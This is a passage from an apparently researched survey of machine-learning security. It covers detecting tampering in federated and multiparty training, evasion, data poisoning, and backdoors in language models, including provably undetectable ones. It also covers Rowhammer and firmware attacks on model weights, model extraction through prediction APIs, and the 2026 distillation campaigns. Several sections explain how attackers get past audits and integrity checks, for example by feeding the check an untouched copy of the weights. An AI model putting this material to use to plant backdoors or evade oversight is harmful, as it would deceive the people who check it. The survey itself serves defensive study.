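- The client compares the loss on its own data under the new model and under the model it kept from the last round it took part in. A tampered model can produce extreme losses on some records.
- The client compares the sizes of the gradients under the two models, since one of the optimised attacks makes them collapse.

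Carletti and colleagues ran 22 combinations of attack, dataset, model and number of clients (10 or 100), ten times each. The detector caught every attack. The false-positive rate was below 1% in 19 combinations, but it was 33.9% and 24.3% in two others, both with ten clients. More cautious thresholds reduced those two rates to 4.1% and 3.7%, and the detector still caught nearly all attacks.

A false-positive rate of 4.1% is high for a test that the client runs in every round. Over 200 rounds, it would produce about eight false alarms. If the server attacked once in that time, only about one alarm in nine would be correct, and the detector is designed to stop training at any alarm. The rates below 1% are much more usable. In the experiment with 100 clients, which lasted 100 rounds, the highest rate was 0.9%, or about one false alarm per client.

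*Hear No Evil* (2025) reaches similar conclusions. It proposes statistical checks on the weights before training starts, and argues that malicious servers are not a serious threat to practical systems that use such checks. The evidence supports this for known attacks. Carletti and colleagues used the published code and settings of each attack, so their perfect detection rate applies to attackers who did not know about the detector. New attacks have appeared since, including *ARES* (2026) and the bias adjustments of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi. *ARES* handles large batches without changing the architecture. The bias adjustments can leave the weights random, so they need not produce the near-identical neurons that the first check detects.

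Clients also have to run the checks. *No More Guessing* (2026), which describes another attack by a malicious server, assumes that clients apply the weights they receive without verifying them.

### A server that checks its clients

*Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (Kuehne-Schlinkert, 2026) considers the opposite case, in which a few companies train together, everyone trusts the server, and some clients are attackers. In every round, the server makes up a secret batch of 16 records and asks each client for a short *fingerprint* of the gradient the batch produces. The server also computes this fingerprint itself. A client that has altered the model will get a different gradient, and so a different fingerprint.

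An exact comparison would cause false alarms about honest clients, because different processors round numbers slightly differently. To allow for this, the fingerprint is made by rounding each number in the gradient coarsely, dividing the gradient into blocks of 256 numbers and computing a code for each block. The server raises an alarm if more than 5% of the block codes differ. At most 3.2% differed between honest machines of different types, while the attacks changed at least 65%. Graphics processors were an exception, because an honest one could differ from an ordinary processor in up to 87% of blocks. The protocol therefore requires clients to compute this one gradient on an ordinary processor.

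The audit detected two kinds of active attack in all 48 cases on a public image dataset and all 48 on industrial quality-control data. The fingerprints caused no false alarms. Detection was just as good with 50 clients, 40% of them attackers, because the server compares each client with its own calculation rather than with the other clients.

A client that follows the protocol but also runs a membership test returns the correct fingerprint. It may take longer to answer, so the audit also measures response times. When the server compared each client with its own past response times, it never caught the attacker, because the attacker ran the extra test in every round and the delay looked normal. Comparing clients with one another caught the attacker every time when network delays varied little, but the false-positive rate rose to 50% when they varied by around 200 milliseconds and to 78% at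 400.

Variation on that scale may be rare between companies. Kuehne-Schlinkert measured two intercontinental connections and found typical variations of only about 2.5 milliseconds. But even on a single idle machine, repeated runs with identical settings produced from 0 to 4 false alarms among 16 honest clients. An attacker can also remove the delay by saving the models and analysing them later.

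A more serious gap in the audit is that an attacker can keep an untouched copy of the model to answer the server's query and run the attack on a second copy. The audit caught none of the 48 attackers who did this. Their fingerprints were identical, bit for bit, to those of honest clients, so no threshold can separate the two groups.

If such an attacker also sends an honest update, it has manipulated only a private copy on its own computer, and to everyone else it is honest-but-curious. But an attacker could also answer the question honestly and then send a harmful update, since the audit doesn't check the updates themselves. One of the attacks Kuehne-Schlinkert discusses evades the audit this way, by altering only the reported update. So some manipulation that affects the other participants also leaves these particular records unchanged.

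Where detection fails, the defender has to limit what the attacker can learn. *Differential privacy* does this by restricting the influence of each training record and adding random noise. A smaller value of the parameter ε gives a stronger privacy guarantee. Kuehne-Schlinkert measured the trade-off involved on the Texas hospital records, using ordinary centralised training. Membership inference was scored from 0.5, for guessing, to 1, for perfectly separating training records from other records.

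| Protection | Model's accuracy | Membership score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 0.79 |
| ε = 8 | 42% | 0.55 |
| ε = 1 | 21% | 0.52 |

Almost all of the reduction in leakage came with the weaker guarantee, which lowered accuracy by 11 points. Reducing membership inference from there to near chance lowered accuracy by another 21 points. The 1983 rule that a defender can prevent passive attacks but not detect them roughly holds for joint training, except that prevention makes the model less accurate, while encryption does not degrade the message.

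### Tampering with numbers that nobody can see

In the examples so far, clients could detect a malicious server by inspecting the model it sent them. *Secure multiparty computation* prevents this kind of detection. In the version that applies here, the data owners split every number into random-looking *shares* and give one share to each of several servers, which train the model together without seeing the data or the weights. For example, 12 might be split into 5, 9 and −2, and no single share reveals anything about the 12.

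Many of these protocols are *passively secure*, meaning that they protect the data only if every server follows the rules. Their supporters often argue that this is enough, since a company that cheated would damage the model, get caught and lose its reputation. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a company would get caught.

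The attacks only require a cheating server to be able to add an error ε of its choice when the servers multiply two hidden numbers x and y, so that the result is x·y + ε. A cheating server can do this in nearly all passively secure protocols. In the example above, a server that changes its share from −2 to 98 turns the hidden 12 into 112. The other servers' shares stay the same, and the altered share looks as random as the original.

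The cheating server can't see what it is altering, so it needs errors that work whatever the hidden numbers are. For membership inference, it adds an error to the model's prediction for the target record, so that the training step updates the model as if the record had the wrong label. Models memorise mislabelled records more than typical ones, which makes it easier to tell from the finished model that the record was in the training data. The server has to know when the target record comes up in training.

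Membership inference on a simple model trained on the Texas hospital records identified 3.0% of members without the tampering and 76.0% with it, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For a neural network, the figure rose from 0.8% to 46.6%. The increases on other datasets were smaller but still clear, such as from 1.9% to 4.5% for a simple model of shopping histories. An attacker could also use similar errors to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes the model misclassify any input containing a certain signal. The backdoors worked almost every time, and the models' accuracy on normal test data fell by at most about four percentage points.

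Jagielski and colleagues call the attacks stealthy because someone who tests the finished model sees little or no loss of accuracy. Some of the attacks fit this description less well than others. The membership attack lowered the accuracy of the neural network for shopping histories by about eight points, which the participants might notice if they knew what accuracy to expect. Another attack reconstructed a training image almost perfectly but reduced the model to random guessing, and Jagielski and colleagues say it isn't stealthy. They tested the attacks in a simulation of the protocols, not on a working multiparty system.

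Even so, the results undermine the argument from reputation. Kerkouche and colleagues had reason to think that tampering carries a risk in federated learning, where each client can inspect the model it receives. In multiparty training, the secrecy that protects the data from curious servers also hides evidence of cheating, so participants can check little except the accuracy of the result.

*Actively secure* protocols restore some of that evidence. Many of them attach a secret-key tag to each hidden number, as an encrypted link does to each message, so that if an attacker adds an error, a later check fails. The tags require extra computation and communication, and because of overhead like this, much of the research on multiparty training has assumed that nobody cheats.

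## Attackers who change inputs, training data or hardware state

An attacker who changes inputs, training data or hardware state always leaves something altered, such as a doctored photograph, a planted document or a weight that differs from the one the developer saved. A defender's chance of finding the change depends largely on having an exact original for comparison, which exists for stored weights but usually not for pictures from a car's camera or pages from the web.

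### Evasion

*Evasion* means changing an input so that a finished model gets it wrong. The attacker looks for the smallest change δ to an input x that gives a different output:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

where f is the model and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. Another common version fixes a maximum size ε and searches within it for the change that raises the model's loss the most.

A filter with two features shows how the calculation works. Let x₁ measure how many suspicious words a message contains and x₂ how many words typical of ordinary mail, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The filter computes

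s = 3x₁ − 4x₂

and blocks the message if s is positive. A message with x₁ = 0.65 and x₂ = 0.40 scores 1.95 − 1.60 = 0.35, so the filter blocks it. The attacker lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by the same amount t, which reduces the score by 3t + 4t = 7t. The score reaches zero at t = 0.05. At t = 0.06 the features are 0.59 and 0.46, the score is 1.77 − 1.84 = −0.07, and the message gets through.

Images are easier to attack because tiny changes to thousands of pixel values add up. If a linear classifier takes 3,000 pixel values and its weights have an average size of 0.1, changing each value by 0.01 in the right direction moves the score by 3,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 3.

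A neural network is not linear, but it behaves almost linearly over a small enough region. There the gradient of the loss with respect to the *input* does the job of the weights 3 and −4. Where training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, the attacker adjusts the input to raise it:

x_new = x_old + η · sign(∇ₓL)

The attacker repeats this step, keeping the total change below ε. An attacker who has the weights can do all of this on a private computer, so the defender sees only the altered input.

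### Detecting altered inputs

A defender can collect examples of any fixed attack and train a second model to recognise them. But an attacker who knows the detector can add evading it as a further condition when optimising the altered input. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, bypassed ten published detection methods. Many of these failed even against an attacker who did not take them into account.

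Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector that works against every change of size up to ε can be turned into a classifier that gives the right label despite any change of size up to ε/2. This is a general reason to doubt such detectors, which many researchers had assumed were easier to build than classifiers that label doctored pictures correctly.

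Take ε = 8. For a given clean picture x, the detector labels x correctly, and for everything within distance 8 of x it either gives the correct label or rejects the input. The new classifier receives a doctored picture x̂ at most 4 away from x and proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts the picture, the classifier returns the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches everything within distance 4 of x̂ for a picture that the detector accepts, and returns that picture's label.

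The search always succeeds, because x itself is within distance 4 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Any picture it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from x, and within that distance the detector never accepts a wrong label, so the classifier's answer is correct.

The title includes the word "nearly" because the distance halves and the search in step 2 would take far too long on a real network. Tramèr argues that the result still matters because the construction needs no extra data, and the available evidence suggested that a shortage of training data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. A detector with an impressive score therefore implies an equally impressive classifier, and researchers know much more about what robust classifiers can achieve than about what detectors can.

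For example, suppose a detector is right 90% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 255. Such a detector implies a classifier that is right 90% of the time against changes of up to 4. The best known classifier trained without extra data was right about 79% of the time against changes of that size. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Later evaluations completely broke many of these detectors.

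This argument applies to attackers who can choose any change within the limit, so detectors could still catch careless attackers or those who rely on a known tool. The converse also holds, so any progress on robust classification would make better detection possible.

### Poisoning

A poisoning attacker chooses training examples instead of a test input, so the optimisation has two levels:

maximise W(θ*) over the added examples A,
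where θ* = the weights θ that minimise L(θ; D ∪ A)

D is the clean data, L is the training loss, and W measures how well the finished model serves the attacker. The inner problem is the developer's ordinary training run. To solve the outer problem, the attacker trains a model on the poisoned data, calculates how W would change if each added example moved slightly, moves the examples, and trains again.

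A spam filter might give each message a suspicion score and block everything above a threshold set halfway between the average score of training messages labelled "ordinary" and the average of those labelled "spam". With nine ordinary messages averaging 2 and spam averaging 8, the threshold is 5. If an attacker adds one message that scores 32 and is labelled "ordinary", the ordinary average rises to (18 + 32)/10 = 5 and the threshold to 6.5, so spam that scores 6 now gets through.

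But a score of 32 is far from every other score in the data, so even a crude check would find it. If the attacker instead uses a score of 8, which is typical of the spam already there, one message raises the threshold only to 5.3. Raising it to 6.5 takes nine such messages, as many as there are genuine ordinary messages in the data.

Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found this trade-off in a published attack on *feature selection*, the step in which a learning program decides which features to use. The optimisation pushed the poisoned point to the edge of the permitted range, where a simple outlier detector could often find it. They then changed the attacker's objective to

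W′ = W − φ·Λ

where Λ measures how much the point stands out and φ sets how much the attacker cares. In one version, the attacker guesses how far from its nearest neighbour a point can lie before the defender calls it an outlier, and keeps within that distance. The poison then blends in but does less damage.

The dilemma applies when an attacker wants to damage the whole model with a few extreme points. A backdoor avoids much of this dilemma because it changes the model's behaviour only on inputs the attacker chooses.

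### Backdoors

A backdoor's hidden rule V marks certain inputs as *triggers*. The model's output is then

r* if V(x) = 1, and the normal output otherwise

where r* is the response the attacker wants. To plant one in a system that reads road signs, an attacker could add training pictures of many kinds of sign, each with a small yellow square in the corner and the label "speed limit". The square predicts the label perfectly in these pictures, so the training program lowers the loss by giving the square a lot of weight. Pictures without the square are unaffected, and the model does well on an ordinary test set. Later, the attacker sticks a yellow square on a stop sign.

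In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the model and its training set. Assuming 1,000 tokens per document, 250 documents make up about 0.004% of the smallest training set and 0.0001% of the largest.

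Spot checks would almost never find so few poisoned documents. On the same assumption, the largest training set has 260 million documents, so someone who read a million of them at random would expect to see about one poisoned document. An automatic filter could check them all, but if it wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean documents, it would produce about 260,000 false alarms and at most 250 true ones.

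False alarms matter less to a developer who only wants a clean model. Discarding 0.1% of the training text does very little harm, so the filter can be useful even if nearly all its alarms are false. It must still recognise the poison, and a poisoned document can look ordinary apart from a few words.

Defenders can also examine the finished model. Neural Cleanse, a tool for image classifiers, searches for a small pattern that makes the model give the same wrong label to many different pictures. Such tools do well on familiar attacks. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* describes an experiment in which several detectors almost always caught a square trigger planted by an ordinary method. The researchers then split the backdoor between the software and the hardware that runs it, so that the software alone never misclassifies anything. Neural Cleanse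 and another model scanner, MNTD, found nothing, and detectors that inspect individual inputs did about as well as chance.

### Provably undetectable backdoors

A better scanner might avoid failures like these, but Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, ruled this out for some backdoors under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their attacker is a company that trains a model and hands it over to a client.

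One backdoor uses a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker adds a component that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the output the attacker chose. Otherwise, it answers normally. A client who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to see any difference, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. This backdoor works with any model, but a client who inspects the model's internals could notice the extra component.

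A second construction, for models that learn from *random features*, withstands even that inspection. In these models, a random number generator sets some of the internal constants and training adjusts only the rest. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data but draws the random numbers from a specially designed distribution. Without a secret key, nobody can feasibly tell these numbers from properly random ones, even with access to the architecture, weights and training data.

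Here the two distributions can be far apart, and a detector with unlimited computing power could distinguish them, but no practical detector can as long as the cryptographic assumption holds. This obstacle differs from a total variation distance of zero, where the records contain no evidence at all.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved the second result only for particular training algorithms, and it requires the attacker to control the training run. An attacker who only plants documents on the web has much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that such an attacker cannot use cryptography to hide a trigger rule if the rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples.

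The proof relies on planting a rule this way amounting to learning it. Suppose the attacker's training procedure turns m labelled examples of V into a model that reacts to the triggers. A defender with m labelled examples from the same source can run the same procedure and get a model that tells triggers from other inputs about as accurately as the attacker's. If V is too hard for any efficient program to learn from examples, the attacker's training run can't learn it either, and the backdoor does not work.

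Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two kinds of rule that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the key was a single secret position in the input. Both stayed at chance when recovering the key required solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

The theorem means that a defender with enough example triggers can recover the backdoor's whole rule instead of blocking one trigger at a time. Detecting that a backdoor exists is a separate task. A defender who suspects nothing has no triggers to learn from, since in practice they come from deliberate testing or from investigating an incident. The result therefore helps most after somebody has noticed something suspicious.

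### Fault injection

*Fault injection* disturbs the hardware so that it stores or computes a wrong value. It is the active counterpart of power measurement. An attacker with access to a chip's supply line can briefly lower the voltage instead of just recording the current. The transistors then switch more slowly, and if a result isn't ready when the chip's clock ticks, the chip stores a wrong value. If this happens while the machine is loading a model, the error can stay in the weights.

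Attackers can also change data in memory. The main memory of a computer or graphics processor (GPU) stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. A Rowhammer attack reads memory rapidly, causing electrical interference that flips bits in neighbouring rows, even rows that the attacking program has no permission to access.

Some bits matter much more than others. A common 16-bit format stores a positive weight as

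2^(e − 15) · (1 + m/1024)

where the exponent e takes up 5 bits and m takes up 10, with one more bit for the sign. The weight 0.5 has e = 14, or 01110 in binary, and m = 0. Flipping the last bit of m changes the weight to about 0.5005, which hardly affects the model. Flipping the first bit of e gives 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. One such number can swamp everything else in a calculation.

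Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA GPU in *GPUHammer*. Osborne (2026) reports in *AI's hidden attack surface* that a single flipped bit reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. An operator would notice that drop almost immediately, but might not know the cause. Errors on a single topic are harder to notice, but to cause them the attacker must flip particular bits, and Rowhammer gives only limited control over which bits flip.

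### Error correction

*Error-correcting memory* can detect changes to a model's stored weights. It stores extra check bits with each block of data, computed so that any two valid blocks differ in at least four bits. If one bit flips, the hardware restores the original, which is the nearest valid block. If two flip, the block is equally far from several valid ones, so the hardware reports an error it can't correct. If three flip, the block can be one bit away from the wrong valid block. The hardware then changes it to that block and gives the software false data without warning.

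NVIDIA recommended error correction against *GPUHammer*, which produced only about 16 bit flips per gigabyte. Error correction was enough until August 2026, when Lin, Qu and colleagues found a much stronger access pattern (*GPUThor*, 2026). GPU memory refreshes rows that seem to be under attack, so attackers also read decoy rows to distract this defence. Earlier attacks on GPUs read the decoys about as often as the row next to the target, but *GPUThor* concentrates its reads on that row. With error correction off, it caused 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four models of workstation GPU, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

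The researchers hammered one section of an RTX A6000's memory for a day with error correction on. They got 11 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't correct, and one silent corruption. Each detected error stopped every program on the card until a reset. If both kinds of error arrive at random in this ratio, an attacker has about a 1 in 12 chance of getting a silent corruption before the first crash, and that corruption may not hit a useful weight. One silent error is too few for a reliable estimate, but an attack that crashes the card about every two hours is conspicuous. The researchers advise operators to monitor the error counters, keep untrusted programs off the card, and avoid sharing GPUs between customers.

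The noise may not last long, however, because the attacker doesn't have to hammer the weights directly. The researchers also used bit flips to gain full administrator rights on the host computer, even with error correction on. An attacker with those rights may be able to change the weights with ordinary memory writes. The hardware computes new check bits for each write, so error correction would treat the altered weights as valid.

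### The attack that CNN reported in October 2026

Eclypsium, a security firm, produced the report *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure* with NVIDIA. According to the report, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), a component with enough privileges can change the weights in memory after the usual checks have finished. Lyngaas (2026) covered the research for CNN on 29 October 2026 in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. Despite that headline, the attack is not a physical fault like Rowhammer.

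The compromised component could be part of the operating system, a driver or *firmware*, the built-in software that controls a piece of hardware. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, identifies the host computer as the easiest target. In principle, the server loads a model and confirms that it is genuine, and the compromised component then finds the weights in memory and overwrites some of them. The model answers users with the altered weights, while the file on disk stays the same.

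*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes two demonstrations of hardware attacks on chatbots. In one, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium said that such attacks take less than a minute, that users notice nothing, and that other manufacturers' hardware is also vulnerable. Two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of these scenarios and that strong memory protections block such attacks.

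Both companies could be right, since Eclypsium's attacker starts from a privileged position and NVIDIA's answer concerns machines that block such access to memory. Eclypsium also sells infrastructure security products, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the threat. The demonstrations show what an intruder could do with this access, but not how often intruders obtain it.

The usual integrity checks come too early to catch this attack. NVIDIA explains that a developer can sign a model file so customers can confirm that it comes from a trusted source and that nobody has altered it. In *attestation*, a separate service compares measurements of the server's hardware and software with known good values before the server receives the key to decrypt the model. NVIDIA describes this as typically a one-time event at startup, so it can detect a component that was already compromised then,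 if the measurements cover it, but not a later change to the weights.

An operator could repeat the check by regularly computing a checksum of the weights in memory. This would catch a stray bit flip or an intruder who hadn't prepared for it. But if the checksum program runs on the same machine, an intruder who controls that machine could give it an untouched copy of the weights. Dishonest participants in joint training passed Kuehne-Schlinkert's audit in the same way. The check is more trustworthy if it runs on separate hardware that the intruder does not control.

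### When a change gives the attacker away

Records of where training data came from, known as *provenance*, have a similar limit. If a developer stores a checksum of every document when collecting it, any later change to a document will cause a mismatch, but a document that was already poisoned will still match its checksum. If the developer later learns that one document was poisoned, provenance records can help them look for others from the same source.

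Defenders can therefore detect an attacker's changes to a system when they have an exact reference, check against it after the change, and use equipment the attacker doesn't control. They can meet these conditions for memory and model files, where the 1983 rule that defenders can reliably detect active attacks roughly holds. The rule fails for evasion and most poisoning, where a detector has to judge whether an input or document looks suspicious and the attacker can design it not to. Stronger attacks tend to be more conspicuous, as Frederickson's outliers and *GPUThor*'s crashes show, but an attacker who needs only one wrong label or one triggered answer can often use a weaker attack.

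## Attackers who only send queries

An attacker who only sends queries leaves no altered file, picture or weight for a defender to find, so the provider has to judge from its request logs whether a customer is using the model or copying it. How much the provider can learn from the logs depends on how many answers the attacker needs. Three answers are enough to copy a very small model, and one may help show whether a document was in the training data, but copying the skills of a large language model can take millions.

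### Solving for the weights

*Model extraction* means recovering a model's weights or architecture, or building a copy that behaves like it. For some models this is a matter of solving equations, as Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). One of their targets was *logistic regression*, which adds up its weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. With two features, the formula is

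p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

An attacker can undo the conversion by taking the *log-odds* of the answer, which are equal to the original sum:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in three unknowns, so three answers can be enough. Suppose the secret weights are 2 and −1, the bias is 0.5, and the service rounds its answers to three decimal places.

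| Input (x₁, x₂) | Answer | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.498 | b = 0.498 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.498 | w₁ + b = 2.498 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.498 | w₂ + b = −0.498 |

The first equation gives the bias. Subtracting it from the other two gives weights of 2.000 and −0.996. The small errors come from rounding.

A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 random inputs are almost always enough to find them. Tramèr and colleagues trained two logistic regressions in their own accounts on Amazon's service, then copied one with 650 queries in 70 seconds and the other with 1,485 queries in two and a half minutes. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) lists Amazon's price as $0.0001 per prediction, at which the larger attack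 would have cost about 15 cents.

This calculation works with any three inputs that don't lie on one line, so the attacker doesn't need to choose them. Suppose an attacker gets another customer's log, which contains the inputs (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3) with the answers 0.818, 0.971 and 0.378. The log-odds are about 1.5, 3.5 and −0.5. The first two inputs differ only by 1 in x₁, so w₁ is 2. The first and third differ only by 2 in x₂, so w₂ is −1, and the bias is again 0.5. If the inputs had been (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the third equation would have followed from the first two, and the attacker could have found the sum of the weights but not each weight.

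Someone who can read the queries and answers can therefore recover this model just as well as a paying customer can, without ever contacting the service.

### When it pays to choose the queries

Choosing the queries helps an attacker more when each answer reveals less, or when the attacker can't work out the model by solving a simple equation. A *decision tree*, for example, sorts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests and ends at a *leaf*, which gives the answer. The confidence score at a leaf depends on the training records that ended up there, so different leaves often have different scores, and the attacker can use the score to recognise the leaf.

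Suppose a decision tree for loans returns a score of 0.87 for a 25-year-old and 0.64 for an otherwise identical 40-year-old. The tree must have an age threshold between 25 and 40, which the attacker can find by repeatedly halving the interval. Repeating the search for each feature and each new leaf maps the whole tree. Tramèr and colleagues copied two trees on the BigML service this way, using 1,150 and 4,013 queries. Each query depended on earlier answers, so a log of other people's queries would be much less useful.

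The obvious countermeasure is to return only labels. If the two-feature model answers "yes" whenever p is at least 0.5, its answers change along the line

2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 = 0

An attacker can set x₁ to 0 and find where the label changes by repeatedly halving the range of x₂, starting with values between 0 and 4. Ten queries narrow the location to an interval of length 0.004 around 0.5. Ten more, with x₁ set to 1, find the change near 2.5. The line through these two points is the model's entire decision rule, but finding it takes 20 queries instead of three. The attacker cannot learn the scale of the weights from the labels, because weights of 4 and −2 with a bias of 1 would produce the same line. In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, label-only attacks matched the original model on more than 99% of inputs but needed up to 100 times as many queries as equation solving.

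Chandrasekaran and colleagues connect this to *active learning*, in which a learning program selects the examples it wants labelled because labels are expensive. An extraction attacker does the same thing with the victim's model as the labeller. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, learning a linear boundary in d dimensions to within an error of ε takes about

d/ε random examples, or d · log(1/ε) chosen ones

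The second figure depends on assumptions about how the data are distributed. With 20 features, an error of 1% and base-2 logarithms, the formulas give 2,000 random examples and about 130 chosen ones. For an error of 0.1%, they give 20,000 and about 200.

### One layer of a production model

Large language models have billions of weights arranged in many layers, so nobody can solve for all of them this way. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two models that OpenAI was selling.

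The last layer multiplies a list of internal numbers by a table of weights to produce a score for every token. Suppose a toy model has three tokens, a single internal number h, and last-layer weights 2, −1 and 3. The scores are (2, −1, 3) when h is 1 and (4, −2, 6) when h is 2. Every possible score list is a multiple of the weights, so an attacker can work out from the scores that there is only one internal number and can recover the weights up to scale.

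A real model computes scores for tens of thousands of tokens from perhaps a few thousand internal numbers. An attacker who collects more score lists than there are internal numbers can count how many of the lists are linearly independent. That count is the model's internal width, and the independent lists determine the last layer up to a linear transformation.

OpenAI's API showed probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise the score of any token they chose. The researchers reconstructed every token's score by raising it until the token appeared among the visible ones, then correcting for the increase. For less than $20, they recovered the last layers of ada and babbage, which had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They estimated that recovering the same layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost less than $2,000.

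OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to make the attack harder. One of the paper's suggestions was to stop customers from raising token scores and seeing probabilities in the same request. The attack would then need more queries but would still be possible, because an attacker who can raise token scores can work out the complete score lists by binary search without seeing any probabilities. The attack never produced a working copy of a model, because the other layers remained secret.

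### Training a copy on the answers

*Distillation* copies a model's behaviour without recovering its weights. A "student" model trains on the answers of a "teacher". If the teacher answers a prompt x with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

L = −Σ log p_student(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This loss is small when the student gives a high probability to each token the teacher generated. The loss on a token is 2.3 if the student gives it a probability of 0.1, and 0.7 if the probability is 0.5. The student can have a different architecture from the teacher, and its weights don't have to resemble the teacher's.

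Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones by training a "student" model on the large model's answers. They call it *adversarial distillation* when someone distils their models without permission. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that the student's abilities depend partly on how many answers the attacker can obtain and partly on the computing power available for training. An attacker who wants a strong copy therefore has to send many queries, and the provider can look for this heavy use.

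A student model can learn more from some answers than from others. The final answer to a mathematics problem may be one number, while the *reasoning trace*, the model's step-by-step working, gives the student thousands of tokens to imitate. OpenAI trained students from the same starting model on either exact traces or the summaries that customers see, and those trained on exact traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's article on OpenAI's November report. Providers therefore have a reason to hide the traces, but research described in Schneier's *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (2026) recovered hidden reasoning from models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

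### The campaigns of 2026

In early 2026 the main American laboratories began to publish figures on distillation attacks. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000).

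In June, Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with its model Claude between 22 April and 5 June. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* puts the number of accounts at almost 25,000, and Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* at more than 25,000. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much larger totals. The averages below assume that "May to July" means three full months.

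| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

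Anthropic noticed the earlier campaigns mainly through connections between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Metadata in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

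The individual prompts were much less revealing. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation that began in early July and aimed at hidden reasoning. The operators got the reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the model, without breaking encryption or directly accessing stored conversations. OpenAI linked part of the activity to Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company offered no hard evidence for the link. A provider can see in its own logs that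 a campaign took place, but it has to infer who ordered it, and outsiders usually can't check that inference.

It is also unclear how much the copying helped. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The exchange counts alone can't establish that, because they don't show how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains in areas such as coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. The copying could therefore have helped considerably, though this evidence comes from a company that wants tighter export controls on China.

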